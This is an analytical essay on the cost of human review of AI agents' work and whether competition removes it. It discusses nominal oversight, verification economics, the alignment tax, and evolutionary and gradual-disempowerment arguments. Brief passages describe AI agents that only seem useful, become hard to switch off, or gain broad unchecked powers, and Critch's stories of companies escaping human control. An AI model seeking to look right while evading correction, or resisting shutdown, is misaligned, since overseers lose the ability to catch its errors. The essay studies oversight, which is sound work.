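# Making human oversight of AI cheap enough to survive competition

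## What human oversight of AI is and what makes it costly

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people checking an AI system's actions or results, with the power to stop, change or reverse them. Examples include a radiologist who rereads a scan after software has marked it and a bank clerk who can release a payment that a fraud detector has blocked. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) base their definition on monitoring and intervening. They add that oversight must be deliberate, which requires an organisation to assign the job to particular people and train them for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harms fewer and less severe. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, although the duties for one large group of them now begin only in December 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

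The meaning of "oversight" is not settled. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for preventing failures before or during operation, and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. Common usage doesn't distinguish the two. A broad sense of "oversight" that covers both is more useful for discussing cost, because an hour of a reviewer's time costs the same whichever term is used.

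Suppose a software company's AI agent proposes 1,000 changes to the company's code every day. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, whereas a chatbot only answers. Each change arrives as a pull request, a set of edits that someone must merge into the shared code. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents a similar situation at a mid-sized software firm. The study followed 802 developers there, and the share of pull requests that the firm attributed to AI rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026.

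A discussion beneath *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a 2024 essay by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, gives a fair sketch of what reviewing such a change involves. The reviewer works out what the change should achieve, reads the relevant code and the tests that the AI added, and if necessary goes through the record of the agent's steps. The reviewer then judges how good the change is and whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole.

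### In, on and over the loop

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) sets out the usual three roles for a person overseeing an agent. A person in the loop approves each decision, so at the software company none of the 1,000 changes goes live until a reviewer accepts it. Approval is then a human step, a point where the process cannot continue until a person acts. A person on the loop watches and intervenes in exceptions. In this role, an engineer lets the agent merge its own changes and steps in when a test fails or an edit touches the payment code. A person over the loop sets aims and reviews overall results, deciding which parts of the code the agent may edit and checking each month how many outages followed.

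Each position has a different weakness. Approval in the loop is the strongest check but also the slowest, and Darapaneni and colleagues warn that it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. People watching from on the loop must stay vigilant, and their vigilance fades. Reviewers over the loop can handle any volume but notice individual harms late. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the positions according to the stakes, which at the software company might mean approval in the loop for log-in and payment code and lighter supervision for the rest.

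Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee code changes in real time, because even the developers of a complex system often do not understand what a change will do. This seems right for an engineer who watches changes as they are merged. It is less convincing for a reviewer who holds a change back until they have studied it, because earlier research links review coverage and reviewer expertise to the quality of software after release (summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026).

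### Meaningful and nominal oversight

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets four conditions for effective control: the reviewer must have useful evidence, enough time to consider it, the authority to intervene, and a way to change the outcome. Oversight is meaningful if it meets all four conditions and nominal if it fails any of them, meaning that a person formally approves but the approval changes nothing.

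A change can look well documented and still lack the evidence a reviewer needs. Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, distinguish between whether a change is correct and whether it can be reviewed. A correct change may still be hard to review if nobody has explained why it exists or how it was tested. An agent's pull request may include a polished description and passing tests that the agent wrote itself, and a reviewer with nothing else to go on ends up approving the change based on its description.

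Lack of time is easier to see. If the company has ten reviewers working eight hours a day, they have 4.8 minutes for each of the 1,000 changes, and a change that needs 20 minutes of study will not get it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified the target.

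Reviewers lack effective authority if they aren't allowed to act on the faults they see, or are penalised for doing so. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on the number of merged changes has good reason not to block a change, despite having the formal right to. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include humans merely "to check a box", with no provision for their judgement. These people may still be blamed when something goes wrong. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux recalled that after two Boeing crashes, people first blamed the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the aircraft's nose down.

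Those pilots also lacked the fourth condition, a means of changing the outcome. A reviewer at the software company would be in the same position if they rejected a change only after it had gone live and permanently deleted customer records. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the powers an overseer must have: to inspect the evidence, reject or modify a plan, pause execution, revoke the system's credentials and restore a safe state.

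Even a reviewer with all four can slip into approval fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). Nominal approval is also hard to distinguish from real approval from the outside. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals held steady at about half. A silent approval need not be nominal, because a reviewer may read closely and find nothing to say. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this measure is coarse and misses damage that builds slowly.

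### The parts of the cost

The cost of oversight has four parts, and only one of them appears on a payroll.

The obvious cost is reviewers' pay. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 changes take about 333 reviewer-hours a day. If an hour costs the company $60, an illustrative figure, that comes to $20,000 a day, or $20 a change. The work would occupy 42 people for eight hours a day, but few engineers spend all day reviewing. In the survey *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), 100 respondents reported a median of about three hours of code review a week. At that rate, the company would need about 556 engineers to review the changes from a five-day week.

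Delays in review cost money on top of reviewers' pay. A security hole, for example, stays open while its fix waits for approval. A study by He and colleagues found that, after their firm set a target for higher output, changes labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developers in the same month.

Oversight also costs a company the work it can't use because it has too few reviewers. Ten full-time reviewers can study 240 changes a day properly. If the company insists on proper study, it can't use the other 760 of its 1,000 daily changes and loses whatever they were worth. This loss may well be the largest part of the cost of oversight, and a company can avoid it immediately by waiving review. The firm in the study by He and colleagues partly did this. Its pull requests grew to 3.1 times the early-2025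 level, while its number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Mistaken interventions are the last part. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases. If reviewers wrongly reject two in every hundred sound changes, the company loses up to 20 good changes a day. This part matters more as the agent improves, because reviewers have fewer real faults to catch but just as many chances to reject a sound change.

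How much review is worth buying at a given price? Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* a measure of how far errors spread through other unreviewed work. The expected cost per action is then

*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

and it is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), provided that this lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that a review costs $20, an unreviewed change does $6 of expected harm and *β* is 1.5. The company would then leave 78% of changes unreviewed. If a review cost $10, it would leave 22%, and at $6 or less it would review everything. So in this model cheaper review buys more review, with no change in anybody's values. Darapaneni and colleagues concede that nobody has estimated the parameters. The model also assumes that a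 reviewed action does no harm, which is generous even to meaningful oversight and plainly wrong for the nominal kind.

### Latency and throughput

Shlegeris argues that people could eventually understand most of an AI's actions if they spent long enough on each, but that there are usually too many actions for this. A developer therefore has to decide how much human effort to allot to each action. At a given quality, Shlegeris says, oversight can then fall short in two ways. Its throughput may be too low, so that the allotted effort produces too few judgements, or its latency may be too high, so that the judgements arrive too late, perhaps while the agents sit idle.

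*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the basic condition for throughput, which is that the number of items multiplied by the review time per item must not exceed the reviewer time available. When it persistently does, and people remain accountable for the errors, review becomes nominal. The software company needs 333 hours of review a day. One reviewer gets through 24 changes in eight hours, so the company needs at least 42 reviewers, even if they work without breaks. The load will also grow. In Naito's model, if it grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortfall by only 2.6 years.

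Latency at the same company is 20 minutes at best, when a reviewer is free as a change arrives. With 40 reviewers instead of 42, the queue grows by 40 changes a day. After ten working days it holds 400, and a new change waits more than three hours for its review to start, though each review still takes 20 minutes. A change that arrives after the reviewers go home waits until morning, no matter how many reviewers there are. Real delays are mostly this kind of waiting. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of respondents spent no more than five hours a week on review, yet many authors waited four to seven days for a first response.

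Throughput and latency need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput and shortens the queue, but it cannot bring latency below the length of one review. If each change builds on the one before and the agent must wait for approval each time, it can finish at most 72 changes in 24 hours, even with reviewers available all night. Only faster reviews, or permission to continue before approval, would raise that limit.

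### Competitive pressure and the alignment tax

None of this would matter much to a company without rivals. Competitive pressure is the need to match rivals on price, speed or output or lose customers to them; armies risk losing battles and territory. Inside an organisation, the pressure often takes the form of a target. In June 2025, the technology chief of the firm that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling engineering output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. This measure counts a pull request whether or not anyone has read it.

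The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of a safe AI system compared with a less safe one. When safety depends on people checking the system's work, the cost of that oversight is part of the tax. If the agent costs $5 to run for each change, a $20 review raises the total to $25, five times what a rival pays without the review. If better tools cut the review to one minute, at a cost of $1, the total is $6, still $1 more than the rival pays. Faults in the rival's unreviewed changes also have a cost, which may exceed the dollar saved. But if that cost falls on customers or strangers who cannot recover their losses, the rival still keeps the saving.

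People disagree about whether cost is the reason organisations remove people from these processes and, if it is, whether anyone can cut it far enough. Some answer yes to both, and conclude that technical work should make meaningful oversight so cheap that competitors keep it. Writers who draw on evolutionary and competitive accounts of AI risk hold that any human step is eventually outcompeted, so the last dollar of cost in the example would still lead organisations to remove people, only more slowly than the first twenty. A third group holds that law and markets decide the matter whatever oversight costs, and that companies keep reviewers only where a regulator, an insurer or a customer insists on them.

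## The case for making oversight cheap

The case for cheap oversight is that the price of a review largely decides whether an organisation keeps it, and that engineers can bring the price down. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Organisations that stop checking AI work do so mainly because people are slow and costly, and much less often because they think the checks are useless.
2. The more value a safeguard sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.
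3. Technical work can shrink the sacrifice while the oversight stays meaningful.
4. An organisation under competitive pressure will keep a safeguard that costs it less than it saves.

If all four hold, cheap oversight survives where costly oversight does not, and each advance in technique lets people keep checking some work they would otherwise have stopped checking.

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people might gradually lose their influence over economies and states. They considered measures such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. These measures, they argued, often sacrifice some value, and the more they sacrifice, the more a company gains by handing authority to AI in breach of the letter or spirit of the law. They concluded that such limits would mostly be stopgaps. Defenders of cheap oversight can use the same reasoning to argue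 that companies have little reason to evade a safeguard that sacrifices very little.

Whether organisations drop human oversight because of its cost is a historical question. The software firm that He and colleagues studied fits that explanation, since humans reviewed a smaller share of its code as pull requests outpaced reviewers. But the figures would have been much the same if the firm had lost faith in human review.

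The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that technical work can make oversight cheap. Engineers can send fewer decisions to a person, or they can help the person judge each decision faster. Either way, the cheaper check may be oversight in name only, which is not what the argument is meant to preserve.

### When a firm keeps a review

The claim that organisations keep safeguards that pay for themselves can be put as a rule. A firm that looks only at its own money keeps a review if

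*c* < *p* × *d* × *L* × *s*

where *c* is the full cost of one review, *p* the chance that the work contains a serious error, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *s* the share of that loss that the firm itself bears. Without *s*, the right-hand side gives the value of the review to society as a whole, because somebody has to bear the rest of the loss. Unlike the model by Darapaneni and colleagues, this rule allows for reviewers who miss things and for losses that fall on strangers.

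Suppose that 1% of the software company's changes contain a serious error, that reviewers catch 60% of these errors, that each one they miss causes a loss of $10,000, and that the company bears 20% of that loss. The company and these figures are invented. A review is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $60 to society and $12 to the company. If a review costs $30, society as a whole gains $30 but the company loses $18, so it stops reviewing. If better tools cut the cost to $9, the company gains $3 per review and continues.

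For a day's 1,000 changes, reviews at $30 each cost the company $30,000 and spare it $12,000 in losses. When it drops them, other people lose $48,000 worth of protection that they were getting for free. At $9 each, the reviews cost $9,000 and spare the company the same $12,000, so it can profitably keep them without becoming more conscientious, and other people keep their protection. On these figures, the company drops any review that costs between $12 and $60, even though the review prevents losses greater than its cost. Technical work can make such a review worth keeping for the company by bringing its cost below $12. A law that made the company bear more than half of the loss would also make the $30 review worth paying for.

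A rival that skips the $9 review saves $9 today but pays an average of $12 later, so it is better off only if it takes the customers before those costs arrive.

The *c* in the rule has to include every part of the cost of oversight, because a tool can lower one part while raising another. If reviewers with a new tool wrongly reject 2% of sound changes, and a sound change is worth $200, the mistakes add about $4 to each $9 review. That brings the total to about $13, and the company drops the review after all. The detection rate matters as much. With the other figures unchanged, a $9 review pays for itself only if it catches more than 45% of serious errors. If a tool cuts the reviewer's time by two thirds but also lowers the detection rate from 60% to 40%, the review becomes cheaper but is no longer worth its cost to the company.

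The harder problem for the argument is that agents improve. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the review is worth only $1.20 to the company, so the company drops the $9 review that better tools had only just made worth paying for.

| Serious errors | Cost of a review | Worth to society | Worth to the firm | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30 | $60 | $12 | Drops it |
| 1% | $9 | $60 | $12 | Keeps it |
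| 0.1% | $9 | $6 | $1.20 | Drops it |

In the last row, the company is right to skip the review, even from society's point of view. The review costs $9 and prevents $6 of expected loss, so the reviewer's time would do more good elsewhere. Anyone who defends human oversight on cost-benefit grounds has to accept that removing a human check is not always a failure.

The verdict changes if the rare errors that remain are much more damaging. At an error rate of 0.1%, the $9 review is worth its cost to society once the loss exceeds $15,000, and to the company once it exceeds $75,000. Between those two figures, the review would benefit society but lose the company money. Losses may well grow, because people tend to give more reliable agents bigger jobs. Very large losses widen this gap, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company with $20 million in assets faces a one-in-a-million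 chance of an error that causes a $1 billion loss, a review that catches 60% of such errors is worth $600 to society. The company can bear at most 2% of the loss, so the review is worth at most $12 to it.

If companies keep reviewers only because reviews are cheap, engineers have to cut the cost of a review about as fast as better agents cut the expected loss. They also need to know what that loss is. A company learns its error rate partly by reviewing, so if it stops, it may keep relying on a rate measured on an earlier agent and earlier tasks.

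### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

In February 2026 Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu built a similar comparison of cost and willingness to pay into a model of a whole economy. The model depends on two costs that change at different rates. Murray puts the idea simply in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*: AI has made work cheap to produce but not cheap to judge.

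One is the cost to automate. Catalini, Hui and Wu rank all tasks from 0 to 1 by difficulty and set an agent's cost of doing task *i* at *i*/*K*, where *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. If *K* doubles, the cost of every task halves. Firms hand a task to agents once this cost falls below the human wage.

The other is the cost to verify, which they define as

wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

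Feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether a piece of work succeeded. It is milliseconds for code that will not compile and years for a venture capital investment. The whole delay counts toward the cost of verification because someone remains answerable for the work throughout, even when nobody is checking it. Experience lowers the cost because an experienced reviewer can foresee an outcome that a novice would have to wait for. With a wage of $60 an hour, a delay of one hour and an experience of 3 in arbitrary units, verification costs $20. If experience falls to 2, it costs $30.

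More experienced people also earn more, and the model includes this. If wages rise faster than experience, hiring more experienced experts makes verification more expensive. For example, if the wage grows with experience to the power 1.5, an expert with twice the experience earns about 2.8 times as much, and each verification costs about 40% more.

An organisation will verify a piece of work only if the cost is within its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for the check. A company with a budget of $25 will pay for the $20 check and refuse the $30 one. With that budget, it can afford verification only while its reviewers' experience stays above 2.4.

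Each task then falls into one of four regimes, depending on whether agents do it more cheaply than people and whether people can afford to verify the result.

| | Verification fits the budget | Verification exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents cost less than people** | Safe industrial zone: firms automate, and people check | Runaway risk zone: firms automate, and nobody can afford to check |
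| **Agents cost more than people** | Artisan zone: people do work that is easy to check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that is hard to check |

The verifiable share is the portion of tasks in the safe industrial zone. A small share does not limit deployment, because firms also use agents in the runaway risk zone and keep the savings. The resulting damage, which Catalini, Hui and Wu call a "Trojan Horse" externality, equals the amount of agent labour multiplied by the fraction nobody verifies and by the degree to which the agents have drifted from what people want. If the software company cannot afford to verify 300 of its 1,000 daily changes, and the drift is 10%, then work equivalent to 30 changes looks like output but is a hidden debt.

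Catalini, Hui and Wu also track a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap alone can be misleading because the two shares may cover different tasks. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, of which agents do six cheaply and people can afford to verify six. The gap is zero, but if only four kinds are in both groups, agents are still doing two kinds that nobody checks.

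#### What widens the verifiable share

Policies and tools can widen the verifiable share by shortening the feedback delay, giving reviewers more experience or increasing the budget. To shorten the delay, Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend observability tools, which condense an agent's behaviour into signals that an expert can read. They add that faster feedback alone would help agents learn as much as it would help people check, so the tools should above all make behaviour easier to interpret. Tamper-evident records of the model, data and tools used to produce a result would lower the cost of checking how it was made.

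Some work already produces results that are much easier to check than to produce, which is the property these tools are meant to create. A mathematician, for example, can check a proof without knowing how the AI found it. Catalini, Hui and Wu stress this asymmetry because it allows people to supervise systems they do not understand. It is one of the better reasons to believe that engineers can lower the cost of oversight without weakening it. But the asymmetry depends on the task, and venture capital investments lack it.

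Experience is harder to maintain. In the model, people gain it through routine work and deliberate practice, and lose it at a steady rate, so it settles at

(routine work + practice) ÷ rate of loss

Suppose that people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and that they lose experience at a rate of 0.1. Their experience settles at 5. If agents take over most of the routine work and cut it to 10% of people's time, experience falls to 2, and each verification costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. To prevent this, people would have to raise practice from 10% of their time to 40%. Catalini and his coauthors call this problem the "missing junior loop", because firms automate the entry-level work that would have trained future reviewers. Simulators can replace some of that training, but they argue that it can only reach the edge of current knowledge, because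 agents could automate any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly. Reviewers' corrections also become training data for the next agent, which helps it replace them.

In the model, the cost of a review rises by itself as automation spreads, so part of the engineers' effort goes to offsetting the increase. This complicates the case for cheap oversight, which assumes that the cost stays where it is until engineers lower it.

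In the model, firms choose how much to spend on verification by weighing its cost against the liability they expect from unverified work. They spend more when liability is heavier or when they run more agents, and less when their agents are better aligned, just as the software company drops its $9 review when errors become rare. Liability aside, firms also spend too little because a firm that works out how to verify something produces tools and precedents that its competitors can use, so it pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. This is a good argument for publicly funding verification research, even if firms review their own agents' work well enough.

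Firms will be tempted to shorten the process by having AI check AI. In the model, this is a trap because a checker that shares the agent's blind spots makes verification look affordable while letting errors through. Catalini, Hui and Wu also favour investing in agents that fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight fails. This doesn't change the verifiable share, but it reduces the harm done outside it.

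#### What the model assumes

Catalini, Hui and Wu have not fitted the model to data. They chose the formula for the cost to verify, and in the core of the model they take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given. They assume that routine human work shrinks as agents improve, and that errors become far more damaging when AI does the checking. They sketch several extensions, including the account of how firms set their budgets, and leave the full treatment for later.

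The evidence they cite from other people's work is suggestive. Murray mentions two of the figures: the accuracy of AI tools on the programming benchmark SWE-bench rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year, and employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16%. The benchmark result shows that automation is getting cheaper. The employment figure fits the missing junior loop, but nobody has yet shown that the loss of junior workers has made verification more expensive, as the pessimistic half of the model requires.

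Clark, in issue 447 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, enjoyed the paper's ideas but wondered whether it was "theory slop". The theoretical sections seemed to him to be more for show than to support the argument. He has a point, since several of the propositions follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, if a task counts as verifiable when checking it costs less than the budget, then a lower cost or a higher budget can never make fewer tasks verifiable. The model is more useful as a list of what to measure, beginning with how the cost of verification varies with delay and with experience in a real occupation.

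The model also lacks a detection rate, which matters for a decision about reviewers. It treats verification only as affordable or not, so it can't distinguish a careful check from a careless one at the same price. Its treatment of delay is questionable too. A long delay is expensive because somebody stays liable throughout, so heavier liability should raise the cost of verification as well as the budget for it, but the formula includes only the rise in the budget.

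### The alignment tax

The idea that safety methods should add little overhead is older than the AI agents that people now review. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set three requirements for alignment methods. They should be secure, so that they work even when an adversary controls the environment; scalable, so that they keep working as the underlying systems improve; and competitive, so that they impose as little overhead, lost performance or restriction as possible compared with malign AI.

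Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the name for this overhead to a talk Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written in 2017 about the extra development time that alignment would require, so the tax originally meant delay as much as money. Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* presents the talk as an overview of the wider effort to make AI go well. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, people can either persuade the relevant groups to accept the tax or reduce it. To reduce it, Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, suggested advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or finding ways to align existing ones.

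Most of this concerns how to build AI that tries to do what people want, and reviewers play only a small part in it. Christiano's example of a particle accelerator is more relevant to review. An AI proposes a design and justifies it with an argument about physics that its overseer cannot follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up whatever such designs would have made possible. To avoid this choice, the overseer needs a better explanation or a way to test the design without following the argument. Spending less on reviewers would not help.

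Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, calls the hope of a zero tax a pipe dream, partly because an AI that waits for people will be slower and more expensive than one that does not. He defines a 0% tax as meaning that making an AI safe takes no extra time or money, and an infinite tax as meaning that a safe AI cannot do certain things at all, however much time and money it gets. Byrnes would reject a proposal with an infinite tax if it also left the safe AI too weak to help with research on the safety of its successors. Otherwise, he considers a lower tax better.

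Byrnes's view fits the break-even rule fairly well. He grants that some testing helps developers build a better system, and he counts only the testing beyond that point as a sacrifice. Likewise, the software company's $9 review is no sacrifice while it saves the company $12. The tax begins with reviews that cost between $12 and $60. For those, Byrnes does not expect low cost to be enough. He hopes for universal compliance through a combination of a low tax, people's selfish wish to keep their own AI under control, and some form of law or coordination, whose details he left to governance specialists.

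Koen Holtman replied that "the lower the better" is the wrong standard. He argued that governments need safeguards they can force selfish actors to use, so outsiders' ability to detect when a company has switched one off matters more than its cost to the company. Byrnes agreed that outsiders should be able to audit a safeguard but maintained that cost still affects compliance. Under the same enforcement, he argued, more people will comply with a tax of 0.1% than with one of 80%, because evasion has its own costs and a small tax isn't worth evading. He seems right, at least as long as enforcement is imperfect. Cheaper reviews would therefore help even if firms didn't adopt them voluntarily, because a legal duty to review would be easier to enforce.

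Cheaper review can also improve safety even if review never pays for itself. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and who choose the measures that add the most safety within that limit. Suppose the software company will spend up to $10,000 a day on review, whatever the return. At $30 per review, it can check 333 of its 1,000 changes and will catch about two of the ten serious errors. At $9, it can check them all and catch six. The company becomes safer as long as it doesn't cut the budget when the price falls. But Redwood Research warns that developers do not necessarily choose safety measures by cost-efficiency. Where they don't, cheaper review may not change what they do.

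Catalini, Hui and Wu come closest to fully endorsing the case for cheap oversight. They think trying to slow automation is futile, and they want the capacity to verify to grow along with what agents can do. Murray reports that Catalini expects competitive pressure to defeat calls to confine AI to assisting people, and would rather invest in tools that monitor AI's output and bring people back into the loop when needed. But Catalini, Hui and Wu also want firms to bear more of the losses they cause, and they expect human review to erode if nobody keeps investing in it. Christiano argues that, in general, safe systems must be able to compete, and Byrnes argues that a small tax is easier to collect than a large one. Kulveit and colleagues say that people evade rules more when the rules demand more sacrifice, and they doubt that limits on AI can last. None of these writers claims that cheap oversight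 would be enough to keep people in the loop.

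## The case that every human step is eventually outcompeted

Those who expect every human step to disappear think that human review will always take some time or money, and that even a small disadvantage is eventually decisive. Some company, army or government will find that it does better without the reviewer, and it will grow at the expense of those that still wait for one. The others will then copy it or shrink. This can happen even if nobody wants it, and many of those who take part may regret it.

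### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

The most explicitly evolutionary version of this argument is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to, and gives an AI that takes over a worker's job as a common example.

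Natural selection can occur without genes. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, known as variation, retention and differential fitness. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three.

Variation means that the members of a population differ. Hendrycks expects many AI agents, because companies, armies and individuals have different needs and will adapt agents to suit them. For example, some owners will tell their agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous ones will tell theirs to avoid getting caught breaking it.

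Retention means that each generation resembles the one before. Developers reuse architectures, training data and training environments, and one agent can imitate another, so AI systems meet this condition without reproducing as animals do. They still meet it when progress is rapid, as long as each version takes something from its predecessor.

Differential fitness means some variants spread faster than others. Accurate and efficient agents win more users, and competitors copy their designs. Hendrycks adds that unwelcome traits can spread the same way. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An agent that a company relies on for its daily operations is hard to switch off, so it is more likely to still be running in ten years.

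Hendrycks supports the conditions with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes in a population:

change in average *z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)] ÷ average *w*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the factor by which each member grows, Cov is their covariance and E is an average over members. Hendrycks applies this reasoning to AI agents, but whether human oversight survives depends more on the companies that use them. So let *z* be the share of its AI's work that a company has people review. Suppose two companies start the year at the same size. The careful one reviews everything and grows by 10%, while the careless one reviews nothing and grows by 30%. Neither company changes its practice, but the share of their combined work that people review falls from 50% to 46% by the end of the year, and the covariance term accounts for this fall.

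The other term measures changes within companies. If a new law makes the careless company review a tenth of its work, and growth stays the same, the combined share reviewed ends the year at 51%. Deliberate choices can therefore outweigh selection. They can also reinforce it, since the careful company may decide to copy its faster rival. The three conditions show that selection will affect oversight, but not whether it will be the dominant influence.

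Hendrycks makes his prediction about oversight in a story he labels hypothetical. At first, people check an AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company removes the checks for efficiency. It also gives broader instructions. After a year of successful advertisements written from detailed briefs, for example, it just asks for a new campaign based on what has worked. The AI agents need more power to pursue these broader goals, so the company gives them bank accounts, control over other AIs and the authority to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist these changes lose out to competitors that adopt them.

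This is a believable account of how a manager reasons, but a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the software company's reviewers, who catch 60% of serious errors, find none in 1,000 changes. The true error rate could still be as high as 0.5%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, if each error causes a $10,000 loss, a review would be worth $30 to society but only $6 to the company. Hendrycks's own list of traits gives another reason for doubt, because an agent that is good at seeming right will also go uncorrected.

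Hendrycks cites the move from symbolic AI to deep learning as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. People could inspect the explicit rules of symbolic AI, while even the developers of deep learning systems struggle to explain how they work. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but the new systems could do things the older ones could not do at all. That is a much larger gain than the hour a company saves by dropping a reviewer.

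### Companies that keep strict oversight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems become selfish. They expect AI eventually to make faster and better decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that kept strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage and might be unable to compete. Companies can copy AI systems and run them without rest, whereas people take years to train. Employers of people must also meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, and few such requirements apply to AI. As people come to expect automation, they invest less in the skills that AI may replace, which makes it easier to hand the next task to AI.

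Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. A clerk or a soldier can therefore restrain an institution without being assigned to oversee it. The break-even rule in the previous section leaves out this restraint because it counts only the errors that a reviewer catches. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, even society's side of that calculation undervalues human steps.

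Laws that require human oversight are the obvious defence, but Kulveit and colleagues call such limits stopgaps, partly because companies will evade costly rules. If some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may also be the ones where people have the least power. Companies that gain from automation can also spend some of their profits lobbying against the rules. Still, these limits give people time, and Kulveit and colleagues think they may be important steps towards something more durable.

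Andrew Critch gives a more general account of why it is hard to stop this process one company at a time. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step, such as a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to stay behind.

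Critch applies the idea in several stories about a "production web", a network of companies that comes to operate without human input. In one version, companies automate management before engineering, and in another they automate engineering first. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline in importance. In every version, people become unable to stop the companies, and humans eventually go extinct. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop that keeps replacing slow production processes with faster ones, regardless of who makes each replacement.

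If this is right, giving one company better review tools will achieve little, because another company can take its place. The stories show how this could happen, but they are not evidence that it will. They all assume that governments eventually fall behind, and their outcomes depend heavily on that assumption. Critch also cites policy research finding that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that its effects are likely to differ between industries. So whether competition removes a particular human step depends partly on what customers and regulators in that industry reward.

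### Two claims about the human step

People who expect human steps to disappear often conflate two claims. The first is that a human step always adds expense or delay, which gives an advantage to rivals that do without it. The second is that a human step eventually makes decisions worse, so a company would drop it even if it were free and instant. Cheaper and faster oversight can weaken the first claim but doesn't address the second.

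Hendrycks makes the claim about quality while discussing why varied groups often decide better than a single expert. AIs might keep people involved at first for variety, but he thinks that once AIs are superior in possibly every cognitive respect, groups made up only of AIs could do substantially better. He writes that a jury may be more accurate than one expert, but not if it mixes adults and toddlers.

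At the software company, review could do harm even if the reviewers worked for free. With the losses and detection rate used earlier, if 1% of the day's 1,000 changes contain a serious error, reviewers prevent $60,000 of losses and wrongly reject about $4,000 of good work. If only one change in 2,000 contains such an error, they prevent an average of $3,000 of losses a day but still reject about $4,000 of good work. On these figures, review does more harm than good once fewer than about one change in 1,500 contains a serious error. Reviewers could avoid this harm by accepting whatever the agent proposes, but their oversight would then be nominal.

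This is a serious problem for anyone who defends review only as a way to catch mistakes, but less so if the person is there to decide what the AI should aim at. A surgeon knows more medicine than a patient, yet most people think the patient should decide whether to have the operation. People can likewise remain the best judges of what they want long after AI becomes better at working out how to get it.

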